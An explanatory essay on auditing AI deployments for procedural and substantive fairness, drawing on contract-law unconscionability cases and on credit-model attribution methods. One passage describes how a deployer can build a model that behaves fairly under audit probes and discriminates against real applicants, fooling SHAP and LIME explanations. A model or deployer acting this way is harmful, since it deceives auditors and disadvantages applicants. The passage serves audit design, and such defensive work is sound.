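# Procedural and substantive tests of whether AI deployments treat people fairly

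## Two ways a deal can be unfair

Unconscionability is a doctrine of American contract law that lets a court refuse to enforce an agreement, or one term of it, because it is grossly unfair. Judges usually ask whether the parties reached the agreement unfairly and whether its terms are unfair. People who oversee artificial intelligence now face similar questions. Companies and public bodies use AI systems to quote prices, negotiate, screen applicants and grant credit, and overseers can examine how a system treats people or what outcomes those people get. Courts applying contract law have more experience with these questions.

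### Williams v. Walker-Thomas

Ora Lee Williams was a mother of seven in Washington, D.C., who lived on a government stipend of $218 a month. Between 1957 and 1962 she bought household goods, including beds, curtains and a washing machine, on instalments from the Walker-Thomas Furniture Company. Each purchase came with a printed form that called the sale a lease. The company kept title to the item until she had paid its full stated value, and could repossess it if she missed a payment.

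A further clause caused the harm by spreading each payment pro rata (in proportion to the amount owed) over everything she had bought and not finished paying for. Suppose a customer owes $10 on a bed and $30 on a washing machine, and then buys a stereo for $400. If she pays $44 the next month, only $1 goes toward the bed. She still owes money on the bed until she has paid off the stereo, and the shop can take back both if she defaults.

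In April 1962 Williams bought a stereo for $514.95. She had paid the company about $1,400 over the years and owed it only $164 before that purchase. She soon defaulted, and the company sued to recover everything she had bought since December 1957. Tsuruda (2025), in *Race, Unconscionability, and Contractual Equality*, recounts that the US Marshals received the repossession order the day the company filed suit, before Williams could contest anything. The company got back a bed, a chest of drawers, the washing machine and the stereo.

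According to Tsuruda, Williams signed the stereo form blank at her front door, and the company gave her no copy. The historian Anne Fleming found that salesmen folded the form so that only the signature line showed, in a study that the law professor Tess Wilkinson-Ryan reviewed for Jotwell in 2018. The fold hid an instruction in capitals to read the contract before signing. When asked in court about the pro rata clause, Williams lost patience and said, "You are asking me about reading things that I never had to ..."

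Williams lost twice. The second court, the District of Columbia's own appeals court, condemned the company's conduct but saw no law that allowed it to void the contract, and suggested that Congress write one. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court above it, disagreed in *Ora Lee Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company* (1965). Judge J. Skelly Wright held that courts already had the power to refuse to enforce unconscionable contracts, and described unconscionability as "an absence of meaningful choice" for one party together with terms "unreasonably favorable to the other party".

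Wright wrote that a court deciding whether the buyer had a meaningful choice should look at all the circumstances, including how unequal the bargaining power was, whether the buyer had a reasonable chance to understand the terms given her education, and whether the seller hid important terms in fine print. To judge the terms themselves, the court should consider the circumstances when the contract was signed and ask whether the terms were extreme by "the mores and business practices of the time and place".

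Judge Danaher dissented. He thought Williams seemed to have understood her position exactly, and he pointed out that shops that sell on credit to people on relief take large risks and set their prices accordingly.

Williams won only a partial victory, though people tend to remember the case as a full one. The lower courts had made no findings on unconscionability, so Wright sent the dispute back for trial. The parties then settled for $200, as Tsuruda reports. No court ever decided whether the contract was unconscionable, but the two-part test survives.

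### A word defined by itself

Section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and other commercial dealings that American states adopt one by one, deals with unconscionable contracts. The District's version dates from December 1963, after Williams made her purchases, so Wright treated it as persuasive authority and based his rule on judge-made law.

Under New York's current law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Unconscionable Contract or Clause* (2014), a court that finds a contract or clause unconscionable "at the time it was made" may refuse to enforce the contract, enforce it without the unconscionable clause, or limit how the clause applies. Both parties get a chance to present evidence about the deal's commercial setting, purpose and effect. A judge rather than a jury decides whether the contract or clause is unconscionable.

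The section does not define "unconscionable". The drafters' official comment, which the D.C. Council (1963) publishes alongside the text, offers a circular test of whether the clauses are "so one-sided as to be unconscionable". The drafters did say that the purpose was to prevent "oppression and unfair surprise", not to upset a division of risks merely because one side had more bargaining power. They also listed old cases as illustrations, including one in which a court refused to enforce a time limit on complaints about a shipment of catsup whose defects could be found only with a microscope.

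*Unconscionability and the Code* (Leff, 1967) traces, draft by draft, how a statute came to define "unconscionable" by using the word itself. In 1941 the drafters leaned towards the view that real bargaining over a term would protect it from the courts. By 1943 merely reading a form clause was enough to bind the person who signed. The 1949 comments went the opposite way and allowed a court to strike a clause even if the losing party had agreed to it "with full knowledge and awareness". In 1950 the drafters replaced those comments with a reference to clauses so one-sided that nobody would expect them. In 1952 they replaced the reference to expectation with the circular definition. They kept none of their earlier answers to the question of whether the manner of agreeing matters.

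Arthur Leff, then an assistant professor at Washington University, thought the drafters had conflated two ideas. He started from the older defences to a contract, where fraud and duress concern how people come to agree and illegality concerns what they agree to. A court may set aside a contract signed at gunpoint, whatever its terms, and it may refuse to enforce a freely agreed horse sale if the law forbids owning horses. Leff divided unconscionability the same way. He called "bargaining naughtiness" procedural unconscionability and "evils in the resulting contract" substantive unconscionability.

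The names are still in use. Courts still typically require some procedural defect, according to Tsuruda, but many let a strong showing of one kind of unfairness make up for a weak showing of the other. Lonegrass (2012) examines this "sliding scale" in *Finding Room for Fairness in Formalism*.

Leff then applied his distinction to Williams's case. He had no trouble with the procedural half, since if the doctrine applied to any bargain, it applied to one made like this. But he found it harder to say what was wrong with the terms. One possible fault was the clause that tied all the purchases together. Of the thirty-seven jurisdictions with statutes on retail instalment sales, however, only one banned such clauses, and neighboring Maryland expressly permitted them. It is hard to call a clause extreme by the business practices of the time and place when nearly every legislature that regulated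 the trade had left it lawful. Another possible fault was selling a $515 stereo to a woman who, as the company knew, could not afford it. A rule against that would protect her by classing her with poor people who buy luxuries, and Leff warned that such classes harden into stereotypes.

His criticism is a stronger objection to the yardstick, the business practices of the time and place, than to the result. Tsuruda gives a reason to distrust that yardstick. Low-income Black customers in Washington had almost no access to credit outside the shops in their own neighbourhoods, a fact no court in the litigation mentioned. The practices were those of a segregated market, where a term could be normal even if a buyer with other options would have refused it.

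### Forms that nobody reads

Williams's form was a contract of adhesion, a standard form that the stronger party offers take-it-or-leave-it. The term comes from late nineteenth-century French law. Firms have ordinary reasons for using such forms. *Contracts of Adhesion* (Rakoff, 1995) traces the practice partly to a firm's wish for stable dealings with outsiders and partly to its internal hierarchy. A company with hundreds of sales staff does not want each of them writing terms.

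Customers sign without reading. Macneil (1984) told a law school audience that nobody could honestly say consumers ought to read long documents of this kind. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the licence agreement. Most of those who did read only a small part of it.

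Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, used the same kind of browsing data and found that making a licence more prominent hardly raised readership, and that the few who read it were just as likely to buy. Both studies concern software, where the stakes for a buyer are usually low, and a borrower might take more care over a mortgage. But Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print*, called it "no longer controversial" that most people skip the small print, and remarked on how odd it is that everyone assumes courts will enforce it anyway.

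This limits what the procedural test can do alone. If an unread form were enough to make a contract unconscionable, almost no consumer contract would survive. Williams differed from a software shopper because her form was blank and folded, and she had nowhere else to buy on credit.

Courts have kept using the doctrine since the 1960s. Russell writes in the UC Davis Law Review that courts from New Mexico to Delaware have used it to question payday loans, mortgages, medical bills and bank fees, and have frequently refused to enforce them.

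### AI systems on the other side of the deal

A deployment here is an AI system that an organisation (the deployer) actually uses to deal with people or make decisions about them. Deployments put people in two different positions.

Sometimes the system makes or negotiates an agreement. It may quote a price, haggle over a refund, or draft terms that a customer then accepts. Contract law applies more or less directly, since a court can enforce the agreement or refuse to. An old problem also carries over to AI. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a paper on using AI to supply terms that a contract left out, calls it odd to ask what the parties would have bargained for when nobody bargained or read the terms.

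Who does the negotiating also matters. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examines 2,136 agreements that AI agents reached over supply contracts, of which 6.5% were economically irrational for one side, usually the buyer. The strongest class of models made no such deals, while the weakest class made them 19.2% of the time, and one small model, GPT-4o-mini, 36.2%. These rates can't be applied to shoppers today, because the deals were between firms and the worst performers are now old models. But the results do show that an agent can agree to a bad deal without being tricked, because it bargains badly.

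In the other position, the system decides about people who agreed to nothing. It ranks job applicants, flags benefit claims for investigation, or rejects prospective tenants. These people have no contract, so a court has no unfair clause to refuse to enforce. Any remedy must come from elsewhere, most often discrimination law.

A lender might use an AI system to handle applications for personal loans. The system uses each applicant's income, debts and repayment history to decide whether to approve the loan and, if so, to set the interest rate, fees and repayment schedule. An approved applicant accepts these terms on a standard form, which makes the loan a contract of adhesion, and she can later ask a court to find it unconscionable. A refused applicant has no contract to challenge, so she would have to turn to a statute such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which, as Tsuruda notes,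 came to forbid discrimination against borrowers by race, gender or welfare status.

The lender also knows a good deal about both of them. The back of Walker-Thomas's contract with Williams listed her stipend and the name of her social worker. An automated lender has more information than that about every applicant.

### What an audit examines

In an audit, the deployer's own staff or outsiders examine a deployment against some standard. They can check both its procedural and its substantive fairness.

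A process audit examines how the deployer tells people what is happening, how the system reaches its decisions, and what safeguards surround it. The lender's consent process is what the applicant goes through before she taps, including whether she sees the interest rate and can find the fees. The decision process is what happens inside the system, such as whether it uses her postcode and how heavily. The safeguards include testing the system before release and giving a refused applicant a person to appeal to. Leff's procedural half corresponds mainly to the consent process, because he was concerned with what passes between the parties at the signing. That would not normally include a shop's private method of setting its prices.

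An outcome audit examines the decisions, prices or terms that people actually received. The auditor uses the lender's records for the past year to compare, say, the approval rates of different groups, or the interest charged to people with similar repayment histories. The auditor needs a standard of comparison, meaning the price, terms or treatment against which to judge whether an outcome is unfair. Leff had trouble finding such a standard for the add-on clause.

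A process auditor who followed a Walker-Thomas salesman on his rounds in 1962 would soon have seen the folded form, but would not have learned whether the prices were fair. An outcome auditor who compared the company's terms with those of other instalment sellers might well have approved the clause under which Williams lost her bed. Because audits cost money and deployers are reluctant to share their records and systems, an overseer has to choose whether to demand a process audit, an outcome audit, or both. An overseer who demands both must also decide whether a good result on one should ever excuse a bad result on the other.

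## What makes a process unfair

An auditor needs to know what counts as a defect in a process. American judges have been working this out for contracts since *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.*, and they look mainly for oppression and surprise.

### Oppression and surprise

Oppression exists when one side has so much more bargaining power that there is no real negotiation and the weaker side has no meaningful choice. Surprise exists when the stronger side hides a term, such as in small print, on the back of a page or in language an ordinary person cannot follow. Both terms come from the official comments to the Uniform Commercial Code, and a California appeals court explained how they apply in *A & M Produce Co. v. FMC Corp.* (1982).

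C. Alex Abatti had farmed all his life but had never grown tomatoes. In 1974 his company paid a deposit on a $32,000 machine from the FMC Corporation to sort them by weight. At harvest the machine could not keep up, so tomatoes piled up and a fungus spread through the damaged fruit. The back of FMC's printed form disclaimed any promise about how the machine would perform and ruled out liability for losses such as a ruined crop. Abatti never read the back, and nobody at FMC suggested he should. The court accepted this as evidence of surprise. It also found oppression, because FMC's sales staff had no authority to change the printed terms and nobody told Abatti that the company sometimes negotiated individual contracts.

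Either defect can occur without the other. Bill Graham, a prominent rock promoter, had to sign the musicians' union's standard contract to book almost any major act. In 1981, California's highest court found that he had no real choice about the form but, given his experience, could not claim that its arbitration clause surprised him. A shopper who misses a fee in a paragraph of legal jargon is surprised by it, even if they could easily have bought elsewhere.

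Courts treat both defects as matters of degree. A contract of adhesion always involves a little procedural unfairness, so judges ask what made a particular signing worse than that. For oppression, California's Supreme Court lists five circumstances in *OTO, L.L.C. v. Kho* (2019): the time the person had, the pressure from the other side, the length of the contract and complexity of the disputed clause, the person's education and experience, and whether a lawyer helped. A job applicant who has five minutes to fill in a packet of forms, as in *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan, Inc.* (2026), has a strong argument on the first two. So does a mechanic on piece rates who, like Kho, loses pay for every minute he spends reading.

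To assess surprise, judges look at the size of the print, the density of the text, the number of statutes it cites without explanation, and the clause's position in the document. The court held in *Fuentes* that poor legibility counts only towards procedural unfairness, because blurry type cannot make a fair term harsh.

The same circumstances can lower the degree of unfairness. A person who had a week and a lawyer, or who had signed the same clause many times before, will struggle to show much oppression or surprise. Business people usually find this harder than consumers do, though Abatti succeeded. A complainant does not have to prove that she tried to negotiate, because people don't expect customers to haggle over a printed form.

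Like Leff's, the procedural half of the test in *Kho* concerns how the parties negotiated and formed the contract. *Sliding Scales of Justice?*, an article in the California Law Review, connects this half to autonomy and contractual liberty, which hidden terms and pressure undermine. On that view, a judge needs to know what the weaker party could understand and whether that party could refuse.

### Three meanings of "process"

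Machine learning researchers also write about procedural fairness, but they mostly mean the decision process, which a customer never sees. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) proposes a measure based on feature attribution, which calculates how much each input contributed to a model's output. The measure compares these contributions across groups and does not cover what anyone told the people affected.

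Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, describe the field's usage more broadly. A hiring model may violate procedural fairness if changing an applicant's race would change the decision, or even if race is merely one of its inputs. They treat whether people can find out how a decision was made as a separate matter, which they call informational fairness. Much of what a contract judge calls surprise would fall under informational fairness, and very little under procedural fairness.

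Two people can agree that a lender's process is fair and mean different things. Suppose a lender shows every applicant the interest rate and fees in large type and gives her a week to think. Its consent process is close to faultless, but its decision process is defective if its model relies on credit history for men and on length of employment for women. Another lender might use an even-handed model but disclose its fees only on the ninth screen. A rejected applicant has more reason to care about the decision process and the safeguards than about the consent process.

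A deployer can get the consent and decision processes right and still decide arbitrarily, so safeguards need separate treatment. Meyer and colleagues study one way this happens. Developers can often train several models that are about equally accurate but disagree about particular people. For models that predict which criminal defendants will reoffend, researchers have estimated that such disagreement affects 44% of cases for one simple type of model and 69% for another. A defendant's result may then depend on which model the developer happened to keep. If every employer buys the same screening software, an applicant it arbitrarily rejects can be shut out everywhere.

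The process can be unfair here even if the chosen model treats its inputs fairly, because nobody checked whether an equally good model would have decided differently, or planned what to do if it would. Meyer and colleagues asked members of the public how such disagreements should be resolved. Respondents least liked drawing lots between the models, which philosophers have proposed, and also strongly opposed the usual practice of picking one model and ignoring the others. They preferred to hand the disputed cases to a human expert, though how strongly depended on the stakes and on whether the decision gave a benefit or imposed a punishment. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), recommends letting a system abstain when it is uncertain and governing bias over the system's whole life instead of testing once before release. Statutes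 that give people a right of appeal add another safeguard.

An auditor can check the consent process by going through it as a customer would, timing the screens and reading the text. She can check safeguards by reviewing records of tests, complaints and reversed decisions. The decision process is harder to check because it consists of arithmetic over many inputs, and researchers have spent the most effort on ways to examine it.

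### Which inputs are fair to use

One early approach was to ask people about an algorithm's inputs rather than study its calculations. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people in autumn 2017 about COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit further crimes. They told participants that judges in Broward County, Florida, used a program to help decide who could go free before trial. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information, including the current charge, the defendant's own record, school grades, the safety of the neighbourhood, and the arrest records of friends and family.

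A majority judged half of the ten unfair to use. The researchers had guessed that eight properties of an input would drive these judgments:

- whether anyone can measure it reliably
- whether it is relevant to the decision
- whether it is private
- whether the defendant chose it
- whether it causes the outcome
- whether using it traps people in a cycle of crime
- whether using it widens gaps between groups
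- whether membership of a group causes it

A person's ratings of an input on these properties predicted with more than 85% accuracy whether that person would call its use fair.

Discrimination mattered less to people than research at the time would suggest. In a pilot survey, participants cited relevance in 74% of their explanations, and reliability and causing the outcome in over 40% each. The two properties closest to discrimination, widening gaps between groups and following from group membership, did not significantly improve the predictions.

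Participants also disagreed a good deal, mainly about the properties of the inputs, such as whether having friends with arrest records makes someone more likely to offend. Those who gave an input the same properties mostly drew the same moral conclusion. For an auditor, this is more useful to know than the fact that people disagreed. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues hoped that data could settle such questions. Data can probably settle some of them, but the causes of crime are notoriously hard to establish, and the survey covered a single kind of decision in one country.

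A more basic limit of judging inputs one at a time is that a list of permitted inputs doesn't show how heavily a model counts income, or whether it counts income equally for everybody. Leaving race off the list does not help much either. Ferrara calls that approach naive, because other inputs carry the same information. In a segregated city, for example, people's postcodes are strong clues to their race. An auditor therefore also has to examine how the model uses its inputs.

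### Comparing how a model treats similar people

*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) presents a method for testing the fairness of credit decisions, based on the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. A model that is fair in this sense should give two applicants with similar finances but from different groups the same decision for the same reasons. The paper defines a model's reasoning as its pattern of feature attributions, which estimate how much each input contributed to the decision.

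To match applicants across groups, the auditor first lists the financial inputs, which are those that reflect ability to repay, that the law allows lenders to use, and that are not close stand-ins for race or gender. Income and credit score qualify, but a postcode does not. She puts these inputs on a common scale and, for each applicant, finds the person in the other group whose inputs are closest. She considers only people with the same recorded result, so that she never compares a good risk with a bad one. If nobody is close enough, she can leave the applicant out.

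Matching always compares an applicant with a real person. Changing "woman" to "man" in the applicant's file and seeing whether the decision changes is simpler, but many other entries in the file vary with gender or race, so changing gender or race alone can produce a profile that almost no real person has.

**Attribution.** Next she calculates what each input contributed to the model's score, using a technique called integrated gradients. It needs a reference point, an imaginary applicant with average values. For each input,

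contribution = (applicant's value − reference value) × average slope

where the slope is how fast the score changes as that input changes, averaged along a straight line from the reference point to the applicant. The contributions of all the inputs add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score.

Popoola and Sheppard use an example to show that the choice of reference point can invalidate the comparison. Suppose their two groups are women and men. A woman earns $60,000, and the average for women is $50,000. The man matched with her earns $62,000, and the average for men is $55,000. The model treats everyone's income alike, adding one point for each extra $1,000.

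If the auditor measures each applicant against the average for their own group, income contributes 60 − 50 = 10 points for the woman and 62 − 55 = 7 for the man. The model appears to reward her income more than his, though he earns more and a dollar counts the same for both. If the auditor measures both against the women's average, income contributes 10 points for her and 62 − 50 = 12 for him. The 2-point gap comes entirely from the $2,000 difference in their pay. The first calculation reversed the sign of the gap because it also included the $5,000 difference between the group averages.

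This holds beyond the example as long as the slope stays roughly constant between the reference point and the applicants. When the auditor subtracts one applicant's contribution from the other's, the reference value cancels, leaving the slope times the difference in their inputs. A neural network's slope varies, so the result is approximate, and it becomes more accurate as the matched applicants become more similar.

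Each applicant now has a list of contributions, one per input. The auditor rescales both lists to the same overall size, so that only the mix of contributions matters, and measures the distance between them. The score runs from 0, when the mixes are identical, to 1, when they are exact opposites. It equals the sine of half the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, so a score of 0.55 means they point about 67 degrees apart.

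Combining this with the decisions themselves gives four possibilities for each pair:

| Type | Same decision? | Same reasoning? | Popoola and Sheppard's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Fully fair |
| B | Yes | No | Hidden bias |
| C | No | Yes | Outcome unfair |
| D | No | No | Severely unfair |

The method is needed because an auditor who looks only at who was approved will see nothing wrong with a type B pair.

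### What the method found

On each of four datasets, Popoola and Sheppard compared their own model with an ordinary neural network and five models that used established techniques for evening out results between groups. They trained their model with an added penalty for treating matched people differently.

| Data | Groups | Score, other six models | Score, their model | Type B, other six models | Type B, their model |
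|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (1,000 people) | Gender | 0.54–0.56 | 0.21 | 68–92% | 17% |
| Adult Income (48,842 people, 1994 US census) | Gender | 0.48–0.60 | 0.08 | 67–93% | 1% |
| Artificial data (10,000 cases) | Invented | 0.29–0.62 | 0.28 | 39–99% | 30% |
| US mortgage applications, 2024 | Race | 0.36–0.40 | 0.16 | 50–53% | 1% |

The mortgage results make the best case for looking inside the model. The ordinary network's error rates for white and non-white applicants differed by less than one percentage point, which is close to perfect on a common measure of fair outcomes. Yet about half of the matched pairs were type B. The techniques for evening out results did not reduce that share. On three of the datasets, some of these techniques raised it sharply, because they made decisions agree without changing how the model reached them, which turned type D pairs into type B pairs.

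Popoola and Sheppard regard using different reasoning for different groups as disparate treatment, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids even when approval rates match. A lender that knowingly judged men on credit scores and women on job history would clearly be in legal trouble. It is less clear how a court would treat a network that learned to do this from patterns in old data without being told to.

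The percentages can overstate hidden bias. In the artificial data, the correct answer depended only on ten financial inputs that had no connection to group. The ordinary network learned this rule almost perfectly, yet the method still classed 39% of its pairs as hidden bias. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that a model that treats everyone identically can score above zero, because matched people are never exactly alike. The differences may be large when there are ten financial inputs to match on and other inputs are left unmatched. Some of the mortgage pairs are probably false alarms of this kind too. Comparing two models on the same data therefore gives safer evidence than either model's share of type B. The mortgage data raise a further doubt, because the ordinary network ranked applicants almost without error. Real lending decisions are seldom that predictable, so one of the inputs may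 have revealed the outcome.

A model can also score well on consistency by giving everyone nearly the same answer. On German Credit, Popoola and Sheppard trained one version with a penalty for different reasoning and no penalty for unequal results. The gap in error rates fell to exactly zero, and they suggest that fair outcomes may follow from fair reasoning. But this version's F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.8235. German Credit contains 700 good risks and 300 bad ones, and a model that approves everybody scores exactly 0.8235 on data with that balance. The model had most likely stopped telling applicants apart, in which case its reasoning was consistent only because it applied no lending criteria. Popoola and Sheppard note that heavy penalties push the model towards giving everyone nearly the same answer. An audit of reasoning therefore also has to check that the model still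 performs its task.

The full version of the model, with both penalties, lost little accuracy on most of the data but took roughly three to five times as long as usual to train.

Another weakness is that someone has to choose the list of financial inputs. For German Credit, the list included age and number of dependants. American credit law restricts the use of age, and the number of children someone supports is hardly neutral between women and men. Popoola and Sheppard concede that a different list would produce different matches and scores. Before running the method, an auditor therefore has to decide which inputs are fair to use, the same question that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues put to the public.

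### Guessing the group from the explanations

Ferrara describes a test that avoids both the list and the matching. The auditor explains many decisions using Shapley values, a feature attribution method from game theory that averages an input's effect over every combination of the other inputs. She then trains a second model, which Ferrara calls an Equal Treatment Inspector, to predict each person's group from the explanation alone. If it predicts better than chance, the explanations differ between the groups.

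The Inspector can catch biases that cancel out. For example, a lending model might take five points from women for gaps in employment and give them five points for staying at one address. Women and men would then have the same average score and approval rate. Gender could still be predicted from the explanations, because women's tend to combine a penalty for gaps with a bonus for the address.

The Inspector also flags differences that many people would accept. If the men in the data earn more, income will contribute more to their scores even though the model gives every dollar the same weight, and the Inspector can use that to predict who is a man. Ferrara's definition of equal treatment is just as strict, requiring that the model's logic not depend on group membership directly or through any other input. Popoola and Sheppard's matching would not flag the difference, because it compares a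 man only with a woman who earns about the same.

The right test for an audit depends on what the auditor thinks of the income gap. If she accepts income as a good reason for a higher score, she wants to compare people with similar incomes. If she thinks the gap results from past discrimination, she may want to know whether the model passes it on, which the Inspector will detect. The Inspector doesn't show why the groups differ, so she would still have to go back to the individual inputs to find out.

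### Whether to trust the explanations

Every test that relies on feature attribution assumes that the attributions describe what the model does. Critics doubt this because a deployer can manipulate the explanations, and because explanations can be wrong even when no one has manipulated them.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, sets out a proof that explanations can fail to reveal discrimination to an auditor who can only feed a model inputs and look at its outputs. A deployer who wants to discriminate can build a model that behaves fairly on the inputs an auditor is likely to try and unfairly on real applicants. Its explanations will then be identical to those for a model that is fair throughout. This is also feasible in practice, because popular attribution methods probe a model with altered files,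 many of which don't resemble any real person's. Researchers have already fooled two of the most widely used methods, SHAP and LIME, in experiments.

Explanations can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. Some methods approximate a complicated model with a simpler one fitted to cases similar to each applicant's. The approximation tends to be less accurate for members of minorities, because the data contain fewer people like them. An audit could then report unequal reasoning that appears in the explanations but not in the model. Two attribution methods may also give different explanations of the same decision, and *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* tests only one method.

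The proof applies only to an auditor who sees nothing but the model's inputs and outputs, a restriction that an overseer can remove. An auditor who has the model itself can calculate the contributions from its gradients, and one who also has the lender's files can run the test on actual applicants, whom the model must treat in its usual way. This makes deception much harder but not impossible. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the reference point to the applicant. That line can pass through combinations of inputs that no real person has, and a determined deployer could distort the model there. So it makes sense to also compare the decisions for matched applicants directly, which doesn't require explaining the model.

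Evidence of unequal reasoning is therefore worth checking with a second attribution method and closer matches. Finding no such evidence is weaker support for fairness than it seems, particularly when the deployer chose what the auditor could see. Popoola and Sheppard go further in their survey, arguing that explanations calculated after the fact can never certify that a process is fair.

A lender can avoid most of the problem by using a model that needs no separate explanation. On a credit scorecard, an applicant gets a fixed number of points for each answer, and the total determines the decision. Because the points show how the model reached its decision, the lender cannot offer a flattering account that differs from what the model does. The survey lists five requirements for fair explanations and rates models of this type as able to meet four in full, while after-the-fact methods such as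 SHAP fully meet none. The remaining requirement, which a scorecard meets only in part, is that people in every group can understand, contest and act on the explanation. The survey found no existing metric for it.

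## What makes an outcome unfair

A lender can show a borrower every term of a loan, give her a week to think about it, and score her by the same rules as everyone else, and still charge her far too much. Contract law treats the excessive charge as substantive unfairness.

### Harsh terms and misplaced risks

California courts look for terms that are overly harsh or one-sided, or that shift risk unreasonably. *Sliding Scales of Justice?* connects this substantive half of the doctrine to fair exchange and social welfare.

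The usual examples of harsh terms are interest rates and penalties. In *Armendariz* (2000), the problem was that the employer's form was one-sided. It required employees to arbitrate their claims but did not require the employer to arbitrate its own. Abatti's dispute with FMC was about who should bear the risk that a machine would fail. The court thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to buy a mass-produced machine with no enforceable promise that it would work. FMC was also the only party that could have prevented the loss, by not selling him a machine too small for his crop. Judges are especially suspicious of a form that makes one party bear a risk only the other can avoid.

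The same reasoning applies to AI. A company whose chatbot quotes prices might add a clause that makes customers pay for the chatbot's mistakes. Only the company can test the software before release, so the clause unfairly puts the risk on the customer.

Since judges assess terms as they stood at signing, a fixed-rate loan does not become unconscionable if interest rates fall the following year.

### Unfair compared with what?

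Leff could not find a convincing standard of comparison for Walker-Thomas's add-on clause. Courts have had more success judging prices, which they have compared with the market price, the seller's costs, or what an informed person would have accepted.

**Market price.** In *Jones v. Star Credit Corp.* (1969), a New York judge refused to hold a couple on welfare to the full price of a freezer. They had agreed to pay $900, before credit charges, for a model that retailed for about $300. In *Carboni v. Arrospide* (1991), a California court struck down a 200% interest rate on a loan, stressing that it was ten times the standard rate.

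This works when there is a going rate. If an AI system quotes every customer a different price, there may not be one, and the auditor then has to estimate it from the prices that similar customers paid. If most lenders buy the same pricing software, comparing one lender with its competitors mostly compares the software with itself. The market itself may also be the problem, as it was for Williams, whose neighbourhood shops faced little competition for her business.

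In *Frostifresh Corp. v. Reynoso* (1966), the seller had paid $348 for a refrigerator-freezer and charged $900 plus nearly $246 for credit. The trial judge let the seller recover only the $348. An appeals court thought that was too little and added a reasonable profit, delivery and service costs, and reasonable finance charges. Using cost as a standard therefore requires deciding what to include in it.

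For a lender the largest item is often the loans that go bad. Take a one-year loan that the borrower repays in a single sum, and assume that defaulters repay nothing. The lender breaks even at

r = (1 + c) / (1 − d) − 1

where r is the interest rate, c is what the lender pays for its own money, and d is the share of such borrowers who default. If c is 5%, the break-even rate is 16.7% when a tenth of borrowers default and 31.3% when a fifth do. A rate of 31% could therefore look harsh beside the market average and still earn the lender no profit, which was roughly Judge Danaher's point about shops that sell to people on relief. There are limits to the excuse. To break even at 200%, the lender would need 65% of its borrowers to repay nothing.

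An auditor can't take d as given, because it is a prediction, usually made by the lender's own model. If the model puts an applicant's risk at 20% when it is really 10%, a rate of 31% will pass a cost standard even though the applicant should pay about 17%.

**Informed acceptance.** English judges in the eighteenth century described an unconscionable bargain as one that nobody in his senses would make and no honest person would accept. An auditor could apply a similar test to a loan by showing people the terms in plain language and asking whether they would sign. But people who can't borrow elsewhere may accept very bad terms even when they understand them, so the test has to ask what an informed borrower with other offers would accept. That borrower would accept roughly what the other lenders charge, so the auditor is again comparing the loan with the market price, but in a market with real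 competition.

No court has adopted a single standard for every case, and an auditor probably shouldn't either. She should name the standard she used, because the same loan decision can pass one standard and fail another.

### One-sidedness and inequality

In each of these cases, the court compared what the stronger party got with what the weaker party got. Nobody asked whether the shop had sold the same freezer to someone else for less. Most audits of AI outcomes instead compare how different people who deal with the deployer fare.

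A loan can be unfair because its terms are one-sided or because the lender treats groups differently. Suppose that 12% is a fair market rate for a personal loan. One lender charges every customer 90%. Its terms are grossly one-sided, but an auditor who compares women with men, or one racial group with another, will find no difference. A second lender charges men 8% and women with the same finances 10%. The women still pay less than the market rate, so a judge applying unconscionability would have nothing to correct, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids the difference.

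The two faults therefore need separate checks, and fixing one can worsen the other. The second lender could end the inequality by raising the men's rate to 10%, but that would cost the men more without helping any of the women.

Inequality between people can be judged by two standards. Group fairness requires some statistic, such as the approval rate, to be equal across groups. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar outcomes. More exactly, the distance between two people's outcomes must never exceed the distance between their circumstances, on whatever scales the auditor has chosen. Popoola and Sheppard's matched pairs come close to this.

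Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* that the Supreme Court's readings of the Constitution's equal protection clause support both individual and group fairness. They trace individual fairness to a 1920 decision requiring the law to treat alike "all persons similarly situated". But they found that the statutes and regulations on tools that predict reoffending contain rules about permitted inputs and about groups, and hardly any about individuals.

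One likely reason is that group measures are much easier to use. An auditor can count approvals without deciding how alike two people are or inspecting the model. Nguyen and colleagues note that vendors keep many of these tools secret, and that an expert witness in one New York case could examine COMPAS only under strict confidentiality terms.

### Approval rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest group measure compares how often the deployer decides in favor of people in each group. Of the lender's 700 applicants, 500 belong to group A and 200 to group B. The lender approves 300 from group A and 90 from group B, so the approval rates are 60% and 45%. The impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest rate among the groups. For group B, it is 45 / 60 = 0.75.

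Four federal agencies adopted the best-known threshold in 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this four-fifths rule, they generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice has an adverse impact on the group selected less often. The rule covers employment, so the lender can use it only as a rule of thumb. New York City's audit law for hiring software also uses impact ratios.

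An impact ratio ignores the number of decisions behind it, and a small sample can produce a large gap by luck. To check for this, the auditor calculates the standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would create if both groups had the same prospects:

standard error = √( r × (1 − r) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B) )

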